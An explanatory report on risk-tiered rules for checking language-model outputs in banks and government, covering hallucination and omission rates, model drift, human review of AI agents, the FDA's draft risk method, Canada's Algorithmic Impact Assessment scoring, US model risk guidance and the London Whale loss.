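# Risk-tiered rules for using language model outputs in institutions

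## What a gating rule is and what it has to prevent

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Institutions use these models to draft letters, summarise records and answer questions from staff, so they have to decide which outputs people may act on. A gating rule specifies what must happen to a model's output before anyone acts on it. Risk-tiered rules require more checking where a mistake would do more damage.

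Complaint letters make a good first case because banks already use AI to help draft them. NatWest Group, a large British bank, deployed 24 new AI models in the first half of 2025 to help with work such as sorting complaints and drafting letters to customers. NatWest reports that AI tools in its retail business have saved more than 70,000 hours by summarizing calls and simplifying complaint responses.

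Suppose a customer of an American bank disputes an electronic transfer of $180. (The bank and all its figures are invented.) An employee investigates, concludes that the bank made no error, and has a model draft the reply.

Direct use means acting on an output without first checking that particular output, so the employee would simply send the draft. The bank could instead impose a citation gate, under which the employee may use the draft only after tracing its claims to sources that support them, such as the account record for the date of the transfer and the investigation file for the reason for refusal. Under independent review, a person or system that did not produce the letter checks it and can reject it. Escalation sends the case to someone with more expertise or authority than the ordinary reviewer, perhaps a fraud specialist if the customer suspects a relative of using her account.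 These gates can be combined, so a letter may need both sources and a reviewer, and a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge it can escalate the case.

Nobody can write a separate rule for every letter, so gating rules apply to use cases. A use case is one model used for one purpose in one workflow. Drafting replies about disputed transfers is one use case, and summarizing the minutes of a team meeting is another, even if the same model does both. Each use case gets a tier, a risk grade that determines which controls its outputs must pass. The bank might allow direct use of the summarized minutes and require independent review of any letter that refuses a claim.

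### How fluent text goes wrong

A database returns nothing when searched for a record it does not hold. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that a model returns something anyway. Models do sometimes hedge or decline, but according to the review, how assured a passage sounds does not reliably indicate whether anything supports it. The polish of the bank's draft is therefore no evidence that the draft is right.

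The best-known failure is hallucination, in which the model invents a fact. The draft might cite a phone call on 3 March that never took place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students facing hard exam questions. They argue that models keep guessing because training and most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

A letter can also be wrong even if every sentence in it is true. When an American bank finds no error in a disputed electronic transfer, it must tell the customer in writing of the right to request the documents used in the investigation, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication. A letter without that notice still reads well. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) treats omissions as difficult to verify because missing information leaves no text to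 inspect. To notice an omission, a reader has to already know what belongs in the letter or go back to the file.

Medicine has the best counts of omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. The comments noted 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Those counts are now out of date, because the tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could take in only a few notes at a time, but a newer model also left out important information. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the passages that an automated detector had flagged as missing. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. Requiring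 only one of the two to confirm an omission is a lenient standard, but even a much lower figure would be a concern for anyone relying on the summary alone.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks among likely next words with some randomness. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 270 questions about computer security. GPT 5.5 answered 97% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94% and Claude 4.7 92%. Among the exceptions, two runs of Claude 4.7 contradicted each other on whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, guarantees anything beyond encryption, though both answers had scored highly for quality. Answers to simple public-health questions varied even less. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), both models kept the same central meaning across 30 repeats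 and five rewordings of questions about H5N1 bird flu.

Even rare inconsistency matters to an institution that asks a model the same thing thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on four runs of all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%. These percentages don't predict accuracy on complaint letters, because the researchers picked questions that some model had already failed, and more than half involve images, where most of the errors occurred. But a bank should still expect that the more times a model must answer correctly, the less often it will get every answer right.

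Running a model several times and taking the majority answer catches only some of its errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested leading models on two sets of questions from the American law school admission test. In the larger set, of 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 errors. A bank relying on agreement would have accepted the other ten or so wrong answers. The paper describes the models' errors as deterministic, with the same wrong answer in all five samples, but that is too strong for this set.

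Finally, the model can change while the bank's rules stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. They examined nine model providers and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer is the one the provider evaluated. Some model names don't refer to a fixed model. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name.

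Choosing a dated model version helps, but may not fully prevent changes in behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later. Only one of the four original models was still available as before. Under the same dated name and with identical prompts, it showed a different overall pattern of favouring some founders over others. No single effect changed clearly enough to pass the strictest statistical test, and the cause is unknown. Providers' notice periods for changes and retirements ranged from zero to six months. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper gives an unannounced change by the vendor as the suspected cause, but ordinary randomness could also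 explain the failure.

### The model, the use case and the single output

The quality of a model, the risk of a use case and the doubt about one particular output can vary independently, so a policy that combines them into a single quantity called risk will put its controls in the wrong places.

Model quality is how often a model gets a given kind of work right, and institutions measure it by testing. Banks have long done this through model risk management, the practice of listing, grading, testing and monitoring the models they rely on. Its central step is validation, in which people other than the developers test whether a model is fit for its intended use.

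A tier addresses the risk of a use case, which depends on what happens when an output is wrong. A better model makes wrongful refusals rarer, but a customer who still receives one loses the same $180. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, also ties controls to consequences.

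A confidence score is a number that expresses how much doubt there is about a single output. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right at that confidence. If the bank's model attaches 95% to each of 1,000 drafts and 950 turn out right, it is well calibrated at that level. Even then, the score doesn't measure how much an error would matter, and a one-in-twenty chance of error may be tolerable in meeting minutes but not in a refusal.

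Staff also can't rely on a model to express doubt when it is wrong. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers did not measure hedging in correct answers, so a hedge may not signal an error. Comparing repeated answers is another way to measure doubt, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that it cannot catch errors a model makes confidently and consistently.

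Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, show how easily the categories are confused. They ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times under each condition, and counted how often the outputs matched exactly. Two small models' outputs matched every time, and the largest model's matched 12.5% of the time. They then sorted the models into three tiers and cleared the two small ones for all regulated tasks. Reproducible outputs are useful to auditors but can still be wrong. For example, a model that left the notice of the customer's rights out of every letter could also score 100%. Assigning tiers to models also puts the same controls on the refusal letter as on the meeting minutes.

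### When the model acts

So far, a person has read the draft before anything happened. An agent, a model that can operate other software, could send the letter, close the complaint and take back the provisional credit the customer received during the investigation. Unlike an output, which a person can read and ignore, an action changes something whether or not anyone has read it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing requests through language model systems, lists authorising an action as a separate outcome from answering, abstaining and escalating.

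Two ways of overseeing such systems have similar names but very different effects. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system work and can step in, but doesn't approve each output. In the American supervisor's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a person on the loop needs both the authority to intervene and the practical ability to do so, which depends mostly on having enough time.

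A draft can wait in a queue while the bank checks it, though the delay has drawbacks. When an agent does the sending, a supervisor on the loop has only as long as the software takes to notice a mistake, understand it and stop it. Agents also string steps together. If an agent misreads the investigation file, it may close the case, send the refusal and debit the account, all based on the same misreading, before anyone looks. The bank can restore the money afterwards, but it can't recall the letter.

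An institution can regain time for review by making the agent stop for approval before chosen steps, but it loses some of the speed that made an agent attractive. Where the agent runs without these stops, Chaturvedi and colleagues would rely more on abstention, meaning that the system declines to proceed when uncertain, and on monitoring afterwards.

### What tiering gambles on

Cost is one reason not to review every output. Another is that reviewers are always at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Chaturvedi and colleagues report repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes mere sign-off when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent enough.

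Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Say the bank drafts 1,000 complaint letters a week, 25 of them contain an error that would harm the customer, and a review takes six minutes. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a review detects and stops. Residual error is the wrong outputs that still take effect after every gate. If *E* is the number of harmful errors, *s* the share of them that falls among the reviewed letters and *c* the catch rate, then

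residual error = *E* × (1 − *s* × *c*).

| Illustrative policy | Hours of review | Share of harmful errors reviewed (*s*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0% | – | 25 |
| Review all 1,000, reviewers alert | 100 | 100% | 80% | 5 |
| Review all 1,000, reviewers tired | 100 | 100% | 60% | 10 |
| Review 200, well chosen | 20 | 80% | 80% | 9 |
| Review 200, chosen no better than chance | 20 | 20% | 80% | 21 |

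If reviewers stay alert, checking every letter leaves the fewest errors but takes five times as many hours as the tiered policy. If the volume tires them enough to lower their catch rate to 60%, the tiered policy leaves slightly fewer errors. But that result depends on 80% of the harmful errors being in the 200 letters the bank chose to review. If those letters contain few of the harmful errors, the bank spends 20 hours on checking and still misses almost as many as it would with no review.

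The bank has to make that choice before anyone has checked the letters, using features such as whether a letter refuses a claim or how much money is in dispute. Tiering therefore depends on people being able to recognise the dangerous cases in advance. When they miss some, the failure is hard to notice, because the harmful letters are among the 800 that no reviewer opened.

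## Grading a use by what happens if the output is wrong

A bank can work out in advance what would happen if a letter were wrong, even though it can't know which letters will be. Grading a use case means answering seven questions about it, preferably in writing, because colleagues can challenge a stated reason more easily than a bare score.

The first step is to identify the decision the output feeds into, because a task description such as "drafting complaint letters" reveals little about the stakes. The possible damage is easy to see when the use is described as a decision, such as "telling a customer that the bank won't refund a disputed transfer."

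The grader next identifies the worst credible error, meaning the worst error that one ordinary slip could cause. For the complaint letter, it is refusing a customer a refund that the bank owes her and leaving out the notice of her right to request the documents. Graders who also count far-fetched outcomes, such as a botched meeting summary leading to the bank's collapse, will put every use in the top tier.

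The grader also has to ask whom an error would harm. Institutions notice their own losses because those appear in their accounts. A $180 loss that means little to a bank may matter a good deal to the customer, who had no say in whether a model drafted her letter.

An error is often harder to undo than it looks. The bank can return the $180, but only if the customer appeals or somebody reopens the file. The grader should write down who would have to act and what would prompt them to do so.

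The grader needs to consider how quickly someone would notice an error. Staff may spot a payment to the wrong account the same afternoon, but an overstated income in a loan file can go unnoticed until the borrower defaults. An unnoticed fault also spreads to more cases, so the grader needs to know how many cases the use covers.

The last question is how much weight the output carries in the decision. A memo that a loan committee reads alongside the borrower's accounts carries less weight than an output that releases the money automatically. The procedures manual may no longer match practice, so it helps to watch people do the work. Some laws class certain uses as high-risk whatever the answers to these questions, and bank supervisors have their own grading factors. Both can raise a use's tier but shouldn't lower it.

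### The FDA's two ratings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs may go on sale, and companies now send it evidence that AI models helped to produce. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), the agency proposed a way to decide how much proof such a model needs. In June 2026 the FDA still listed the proposal as a draft, "not for implementation", and even a final version would be a nonbinding recommendation.

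A company using the method first states the question that the model will help answer. It then describes the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and any other evidence that bears on the question. Next it assesses model risk, which the FDA defines as the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm, not as flaws in the model itself. In the remaining four steps, the company plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate for that use.

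Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The company rates each independently. It rates the consequence as if the model did not exist, based on how severe and how probable the harm would be. The FDA notes that some risk tools also consider how easily people can detect the harm.

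The agency gives two hypothetical examples, neither of which involves a language model. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants can safely go home, based on lab values and other baseline data. The model's prediction alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A wrong prediction could leave someone at home during the reaction, so the consequence is high too, and the model risk is high.

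An AI system inspects images of every vial of Drug B to check how full it is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria and more detail about them for high-risk models, and may ask for very little for some low-risk models.

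This is a good starting point for a bank, because people who know nothing about machine learning can supply both ratings. It doesn't transfer perfectly, because the FDA adapted the concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The FDA's draft also excludes internal workflows and the drafting of submissions unless they affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies, and those excluded uses make up much of what institutions do with language models.

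When graders judge how much influence a model has, they should count only the checks that would exist whatever the tier. Otherwise the grading can become circular. Suppose a bank puts a use in a high tier and adds a reviewer, as the tier requires. Someone could then argue that the reviewer reduces the model's influence, so the tier falls and the bank removes the reviewer. In the vial example, Drug B's batch sampling counts because it is part of release testing anyway, though sampling is much better at catching a fault that affects a whole batch than one badly filled vial.

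### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a points system for software that makes or supports administrative decisions, whether or not a language model is involved. Departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final result. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

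The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact questions cover people's rights, privacy, health and economic interests, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of those points, and nothing otherwise. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

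The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the following main requirements for each level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | No human needed | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | No human needed | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human decides | Head of the department |
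| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human decides | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must publish the peer review or a plain-language summary before launch. They can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a person can intervene.

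The rules have changed since 2023. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that departments submit a summary of their compliance before launch. It also proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides, and that peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. At least some of these proposals took effect. The May 2026 page includes an instruction for departments to approve their assessments and cites a second reporting rule that the 2023 text lacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists accuracy testing, another of the proposals, among the requirements at every level. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

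Because of the mitigation deduction, a single mitigation point can move a system down a level. A system with 98 risk points (58% of the maximum) and 61 mitigation points is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, it crosses the 80% threshold for the deduction, its score drops to 49%, and it moves to Level II, where no human has to make the final decision.

Adding points across areas causes a bigger problem. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. A real system would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 34 of them to reach Level III. The directive describes Level II effects as likely reversible and short-term, so a system's score can put it in a level whose description doesn't match its effects. An earlier version of the questionnaire had the same weakness, with impact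 worth 42 of 126 points.

### Four uses at one bank

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the invented American bank grades four uses. The bank scores each use on six factors, from 1 (least worrying) to 4 (most worrying). It also has four tiers, with Tier 4 the strictest. All figures here are illustrative.

The model summarizes 2,000 internal meetings a month. The worst credible error is a wrong action item, which someone who attended will probably correct the next day.

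It also drafts 1,000 complaint replies a week, after an employee has decided each case. A customer may wrongly lose $180 and never find out that she could have asked for the documents.

The model writes thirty credit memos a month, each on a business loan of up to $250,000. A loan committee reads each memo along with the applicant's accounts. If a memo overstates the applicant's cash flow, the bank may not discover the error until the borrower stops paying.

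Finally, an agent sends about 80 payments a month for business customers. A forged message about changed account details could lead it to send $400,000 to a fraudster. The bank would notice within hours, but probably after the fraudster had moved the money elsewhere.

| Illustrative scores | Meeting summaries | Complaint replies | Credit memos | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
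| Who bears it | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Time until someone notices | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Number of cases | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in the decision | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| **Tier by average, rounded** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Tier by highest score** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Tier by mixed rule** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The payment agent and the complaint replies have the same average risk score, because the agent's low volume and the quick discovery of its errors offset its potential to lose $400,000 permanently. That makes little sense, since noticing an error within hours helps only if someone can still do something about it.

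Taking the highest score avoids this but puts three of the four uses in the top tier and none below Tier 3. Meeting summaries reach Tier 3 only because there are so many of them. If Tier 3 required a six-minute review of each summary, the bank would spend 200 hours a month looking for wrong action items, and its reviewers would have less attention for the payments.

The mixed rule starts with a rough version of the FDA's method, averaging the scores for the worst error and the weight and rounding up. A use then moves up one tier, to a maximum of 4, if at least three of the other four factors score 3 or more. Complaint replies start in Tier 2 and move up to Tier 3 because the customer bears the harm, errors are slow to surface and there are many letters. Credit memos start in Tier 3 and stay there.

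This rule is unproven, and other cut-offs would give other tiers. A bank can test its rule on a dozen uses that experienced staff have already ranked by hand. Where the rankings disagree, either the rule or the staff ranking has a flaw, and it's worth finding out which before applying the rule to hundreds of uses.

### How grades go wrong

The person who knows a project best usually also wants it to go ahead. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, and several features of the questionnaire make a low score easy to reach. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the score updates in real time as people answer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site invites staff to use the tool as many times as they need. Repeating the assessment is sensible while a design is changing, but it also lets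 staff learn which answers bring the level down. The Secretariat tells staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so a project can score lower because staff know less about it. A bank would be wiser to give unknowns the highest score until someone finds out the answer.

Outsiders have little information against which to check the answers in a risk assessment. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the published assessment of a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long-form explanation.

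Peer reviewers could catch a score that is too low, but the directive requires them only from Level II up, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list 30 points and Level I for a machine-learning tool, not a language model, that helps manage Employment Insurance work. That score may well be correct, but the directive doesn't require an outside expert to confirm it. The new approval step may not help much either, because the official who approves the assessment is normally responsible for the program that uses the system.

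No published audit seems to have re-scored a sample of Canadian assessments to check how often departments chose the right level. The nearest evidence is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which covers a provincial process with its own rules. Ontario's ministries assess the risks of their own projects, and the province had not decided who should track projects after endorsing them. It had also approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, although five of them had not submitted the required threat and privacy assessments. The audit shows that an approval can go ahead without a required assessment, but it does not report whether project owners understate their risk scores.

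An institution can reduce the temptation by having the owner supply the facts and someone outside the project assign the scores. That person should also check how the owner defines each use. Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 weekly complaint replies refuse a claim, and the owner asks to grade those separately. The request is reasonable, since refusals do more damage than refunds, but the smaller volume lowers their score for number of cases from 4 to 2. The mixed rule then no longer moves them up, and the most harmful letters drop to Tier 2. Counting cases across the whole original workflow prevents this.

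A grade can also become wrong over time as people change how they use a tool. The bank approved its complaint tool to write up decisions that employees had already made. An employee short of time might start giving it the investigation file before deciding, then read the draft to find out whether the claim is valid. The tool would then be making the decision, even though the software is the same and everyone still calls it a drafting tool. Its weight would rise from 2 to 4, which would put it in Tier 4.

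Canada's rules address part of this problem because they apply whatever a system is labeled. Under the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one. Departments must also update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, but people may not recognize a gradual shift in habits as a change. The bank could look for such a shift by checking in its records whether employees log their decision before they open the draft. The rate at which employees overrule the model is harder to interpret, because a falling rate could mean that the drafts have improved or that employees have stopped thinking about them.

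Grading a use by its worst single error can also make a small, common harm look trivial. If the bank sent all 25 harmful drafts each week and each cost a customer $180, customers would lose $234,000 a year. That is nearly as much as the bank could lose on its largest business loan, but no single letter would draw attention. The mixed rule counts volume because the FDA's two ratings don't measure it separately.

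Even a rule that counts cases grades each use separately. The same customer may receive a wrong refusal and then a misleading reply to her appeal, each from a use with a modest grade. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals mention the cumulative impact of AI on individuals, groups and communities, but only as something to consider when deciding which uses to ban. To detect cumulative harm to a customer, a bank has to compare its use cases by customer.

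## How banks grade and test their models

A tier determines how much checking a use case needs, but a bank also has to find out whether the model can do the work. Banks have long had to do this for numerical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the OCC set out a common procedure. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

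On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter text that excludes generative AI, including language models. The older text is still the better one to learn from because it explains the work in much more detail.

### From inventory to monitoring

Suppose the invented bank has a statistical model that estimates the chance that a small business will default on its loan within a year. (The figures are again illustrative.) The bank first enters the model in an inventory. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to the letter, an entry covers the model's purpose, how staff actually use it, any restrictions on that use, who is responsible for it and when the next validation is due. One party keeps the inventory for the whole firm, because several models may depend on the same data and go wrong together.

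The bank then grades the model by materiality, which is roughly how much the bank's decisions and finances depend on it. A model that helps price every business loan needs far more testing than one that forecasts visits to a branch.

The developers run the first tests. They check the model's accuracy and give it extreme inputs to find where it stops working. For the loan model, those inputs might be a firm with no revenue, or interest rates at twice today's level.

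Banks normally validate a model before anyone relies on it. The Federal Reserve and OCC generally expect the validators to be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it is found valid. Developers may do some of the work if an independent party reviews it critically and runs additional tests.

Validators examine a model's conceptual soundness, which means whether its design suits its purpose. They check the assumptions, the choice of variables and whether the data represent the bank's own borrowers. A model built on data from restaurants during a boom may predict poorly for construction firms in a recession. Validators also change an input slightly to see how much the output changes. If a 1% fall in revenue doubles the predicted chance of default, something is probably wrong.

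Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. If a bank has 2,000 loans and the model gives each a 3% chance of default within a year, the bank expects 60 defaults. If the estimate were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the total would fall between about 45 and 75 in 19 years out of 20. Ninety defaults would be a reason to investigate. The model might still be sound, though, because defaults cluster in bad years, which makes the true range wider.

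After launch, the bank repeats these tests regularly and reviews each model at least once a year. It also studies overrides, cases where staff set aside the model's output. If staff override the model often, or their overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

The bank can also limit a model's use, for example by restricting the loan model to loans of up to $250,000 because the test data included no larger loans. When validators find a serious fault, the 2011 guidance permits use only under very tight constraints, if at all, until someone fixes the fault.

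Grading and testing models both rely on what supervisors call effective challenge, which is criticism by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports.

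People who use a model every day are useful but unreliable critics, because they are less likely to object to results that suit them. A lending team, for example, will soon complain about a model that turns away good customers, but may take much longer to complain about one that approves too many loans.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had such a procedure in 2012 and still lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades came from the London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Rivals nicknamed the trader behind them the London Whale because the positions were so large.

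The office tracked its risk partly through value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. In January 2012 the office was over its limit. The bank then approved a new model, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss. That ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

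JPMorgan's task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would have recorded a move of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were and lowered the estimated risk, though the task force could not determine by how much.

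The bank's model reviewers examined the model before it went into use, concentrating on the method and on test results that the investment office itself supplied. They noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model anyway. The office was supposed to automate the calculation later, but nobody checked whether it had.

The bank reviewed the model's design but failed to verify that the spreadsheets implemented it. It also let people rely on the model before anyone had fixed a weakness that the reviewers had identified. The 2011 guidance, then less than a year old, specifically warned about spreadsheets. Within the office, some risk managers did not feel independent enough to question the traders, and the new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the positions grew.

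The spreadsheet does not explain the whole loss, and other managers share the blame. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, so the bank had plenty of other warnings. People might have explained away a correct estimate too.

Given this case, gating rules should make any conditional approval of a tool lapse on a set date unless the owner proves that the required fix is in place. Otherwise, the condition depends on someone remembering it.

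### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. Over time, banks came to treat the guidance as a set of rules. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) cites feedback that people were applying it more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC told those banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

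All three agencies then issued the replacement. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
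| Banks concerned | All that the two agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Analysis of overrides | Part of monitoring | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

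Orrick gives the earlier asset threshold as $1 billion. The 2011 text from the Federal Reserve and the OCC doesn't include that figure, which seems to come from the FDIC's later adoption of the text. The new guidance can still apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet sums, and software that only follows fixed rules. It would still have covered JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, which applied statistical theory. But that model's worst known error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so a bank would misread the change if it stopped checking spreadsheets because they aren't models.

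The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes grading more explicitly than earlier guidance did. A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. The bank weighs that risk in light of the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output, and the bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks as riskier. The bank also considers how the model is used, because even a sound model becomes risky when somebody misapplies it. For an immaterial model, the bank may need only to list it, monitor it and check whether it has become material.

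This grading measures risk to the bank. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 text covered adverse consequences generally, including bad decisions and damage to reputation. The method doesn't count the customer's loss, so a bank that uses it for complaint letters has to add that.

The agencies also state that they won't criticize a bank for departing from the guidance. But in a footnote they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A complaint letter that omits a legally required notice would still be a violation, regardless of what the guidance covers.

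Another footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". This changed little for drafting tools, because the 2011 definition required a quantitative output and a letter isn't quantitative. The exclusion matters more when a language model produces a number, such as an estimate of each borrower's chance of default. The 2011 definition would have covered that use and the 2026 guidance doesn't, although it still covers a conventional statistical model doing the same job.

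The Federal Reserve still expects banks to control tools that its model risk guidance excludes, with the controls determined by each bank's own risk management and governance practices. But the OCC withdrew a 2021 handbook that had called more directly for risk management in proportion to the function an AI system supports, even if the system did not count as a model. The agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, described that request as still planned. Supervisors have dealt with generative AI in separate material.

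### What carries over to language models

Much of the old procedure still fits, and a bank is free to use those parts. Tiering still works once the bank counts harm to customers. Limits on use need almost no change. For example, the bank can restrict the complaint tool to decisions already made by setting the software to produce a draft only after the employee has logged a decision.

The independence requirement also applies to language models. The validator has to be independent of the complaints department, which wrote the model's instructions, chose which files it sees and wants the hours it would save. Independence from the vendor that developed the model is not enough, because everyone at the bank meets that condition.

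Orrick reads the 2026 text as giving less weight to independence, since it ties the quality of validation to the rigor of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organization. The change is modest, because effective challenge still requires "sufficient independence", and the Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by results.

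Validation is harder for a language model than for a loan model. The loan model produces one number, which the bank can compare a year later with whether the borrower defaulted. A complaint reply has no single right answer, but it can still be plainly wrong, and the bank can test for that. Validators can run the language model on past cases and check whether the amount in each draft matches the account record, whether the stated reason matches the investigation file, and whether the notice of the customer's rights is included.

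Tests need more cases than people tend to expect. If 25 drafts in 1,000 contain a harmful error, as in the earlier example, a test of 100 drafts has about an 8% chance of including no harmful errors (0.975 to the 100th power). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the bank needs about 300 drafts in a row without a harmful error. That holds only if the test cases resemble next month's complaints and the markers miss nothing.

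Real outcomes help less than they do with loans. The bank can count how many refusals it reverses on appeal, but a customer who never learned that she could see the documents is less likely to appeal, so the worst letters may lead to the fewest reversals.

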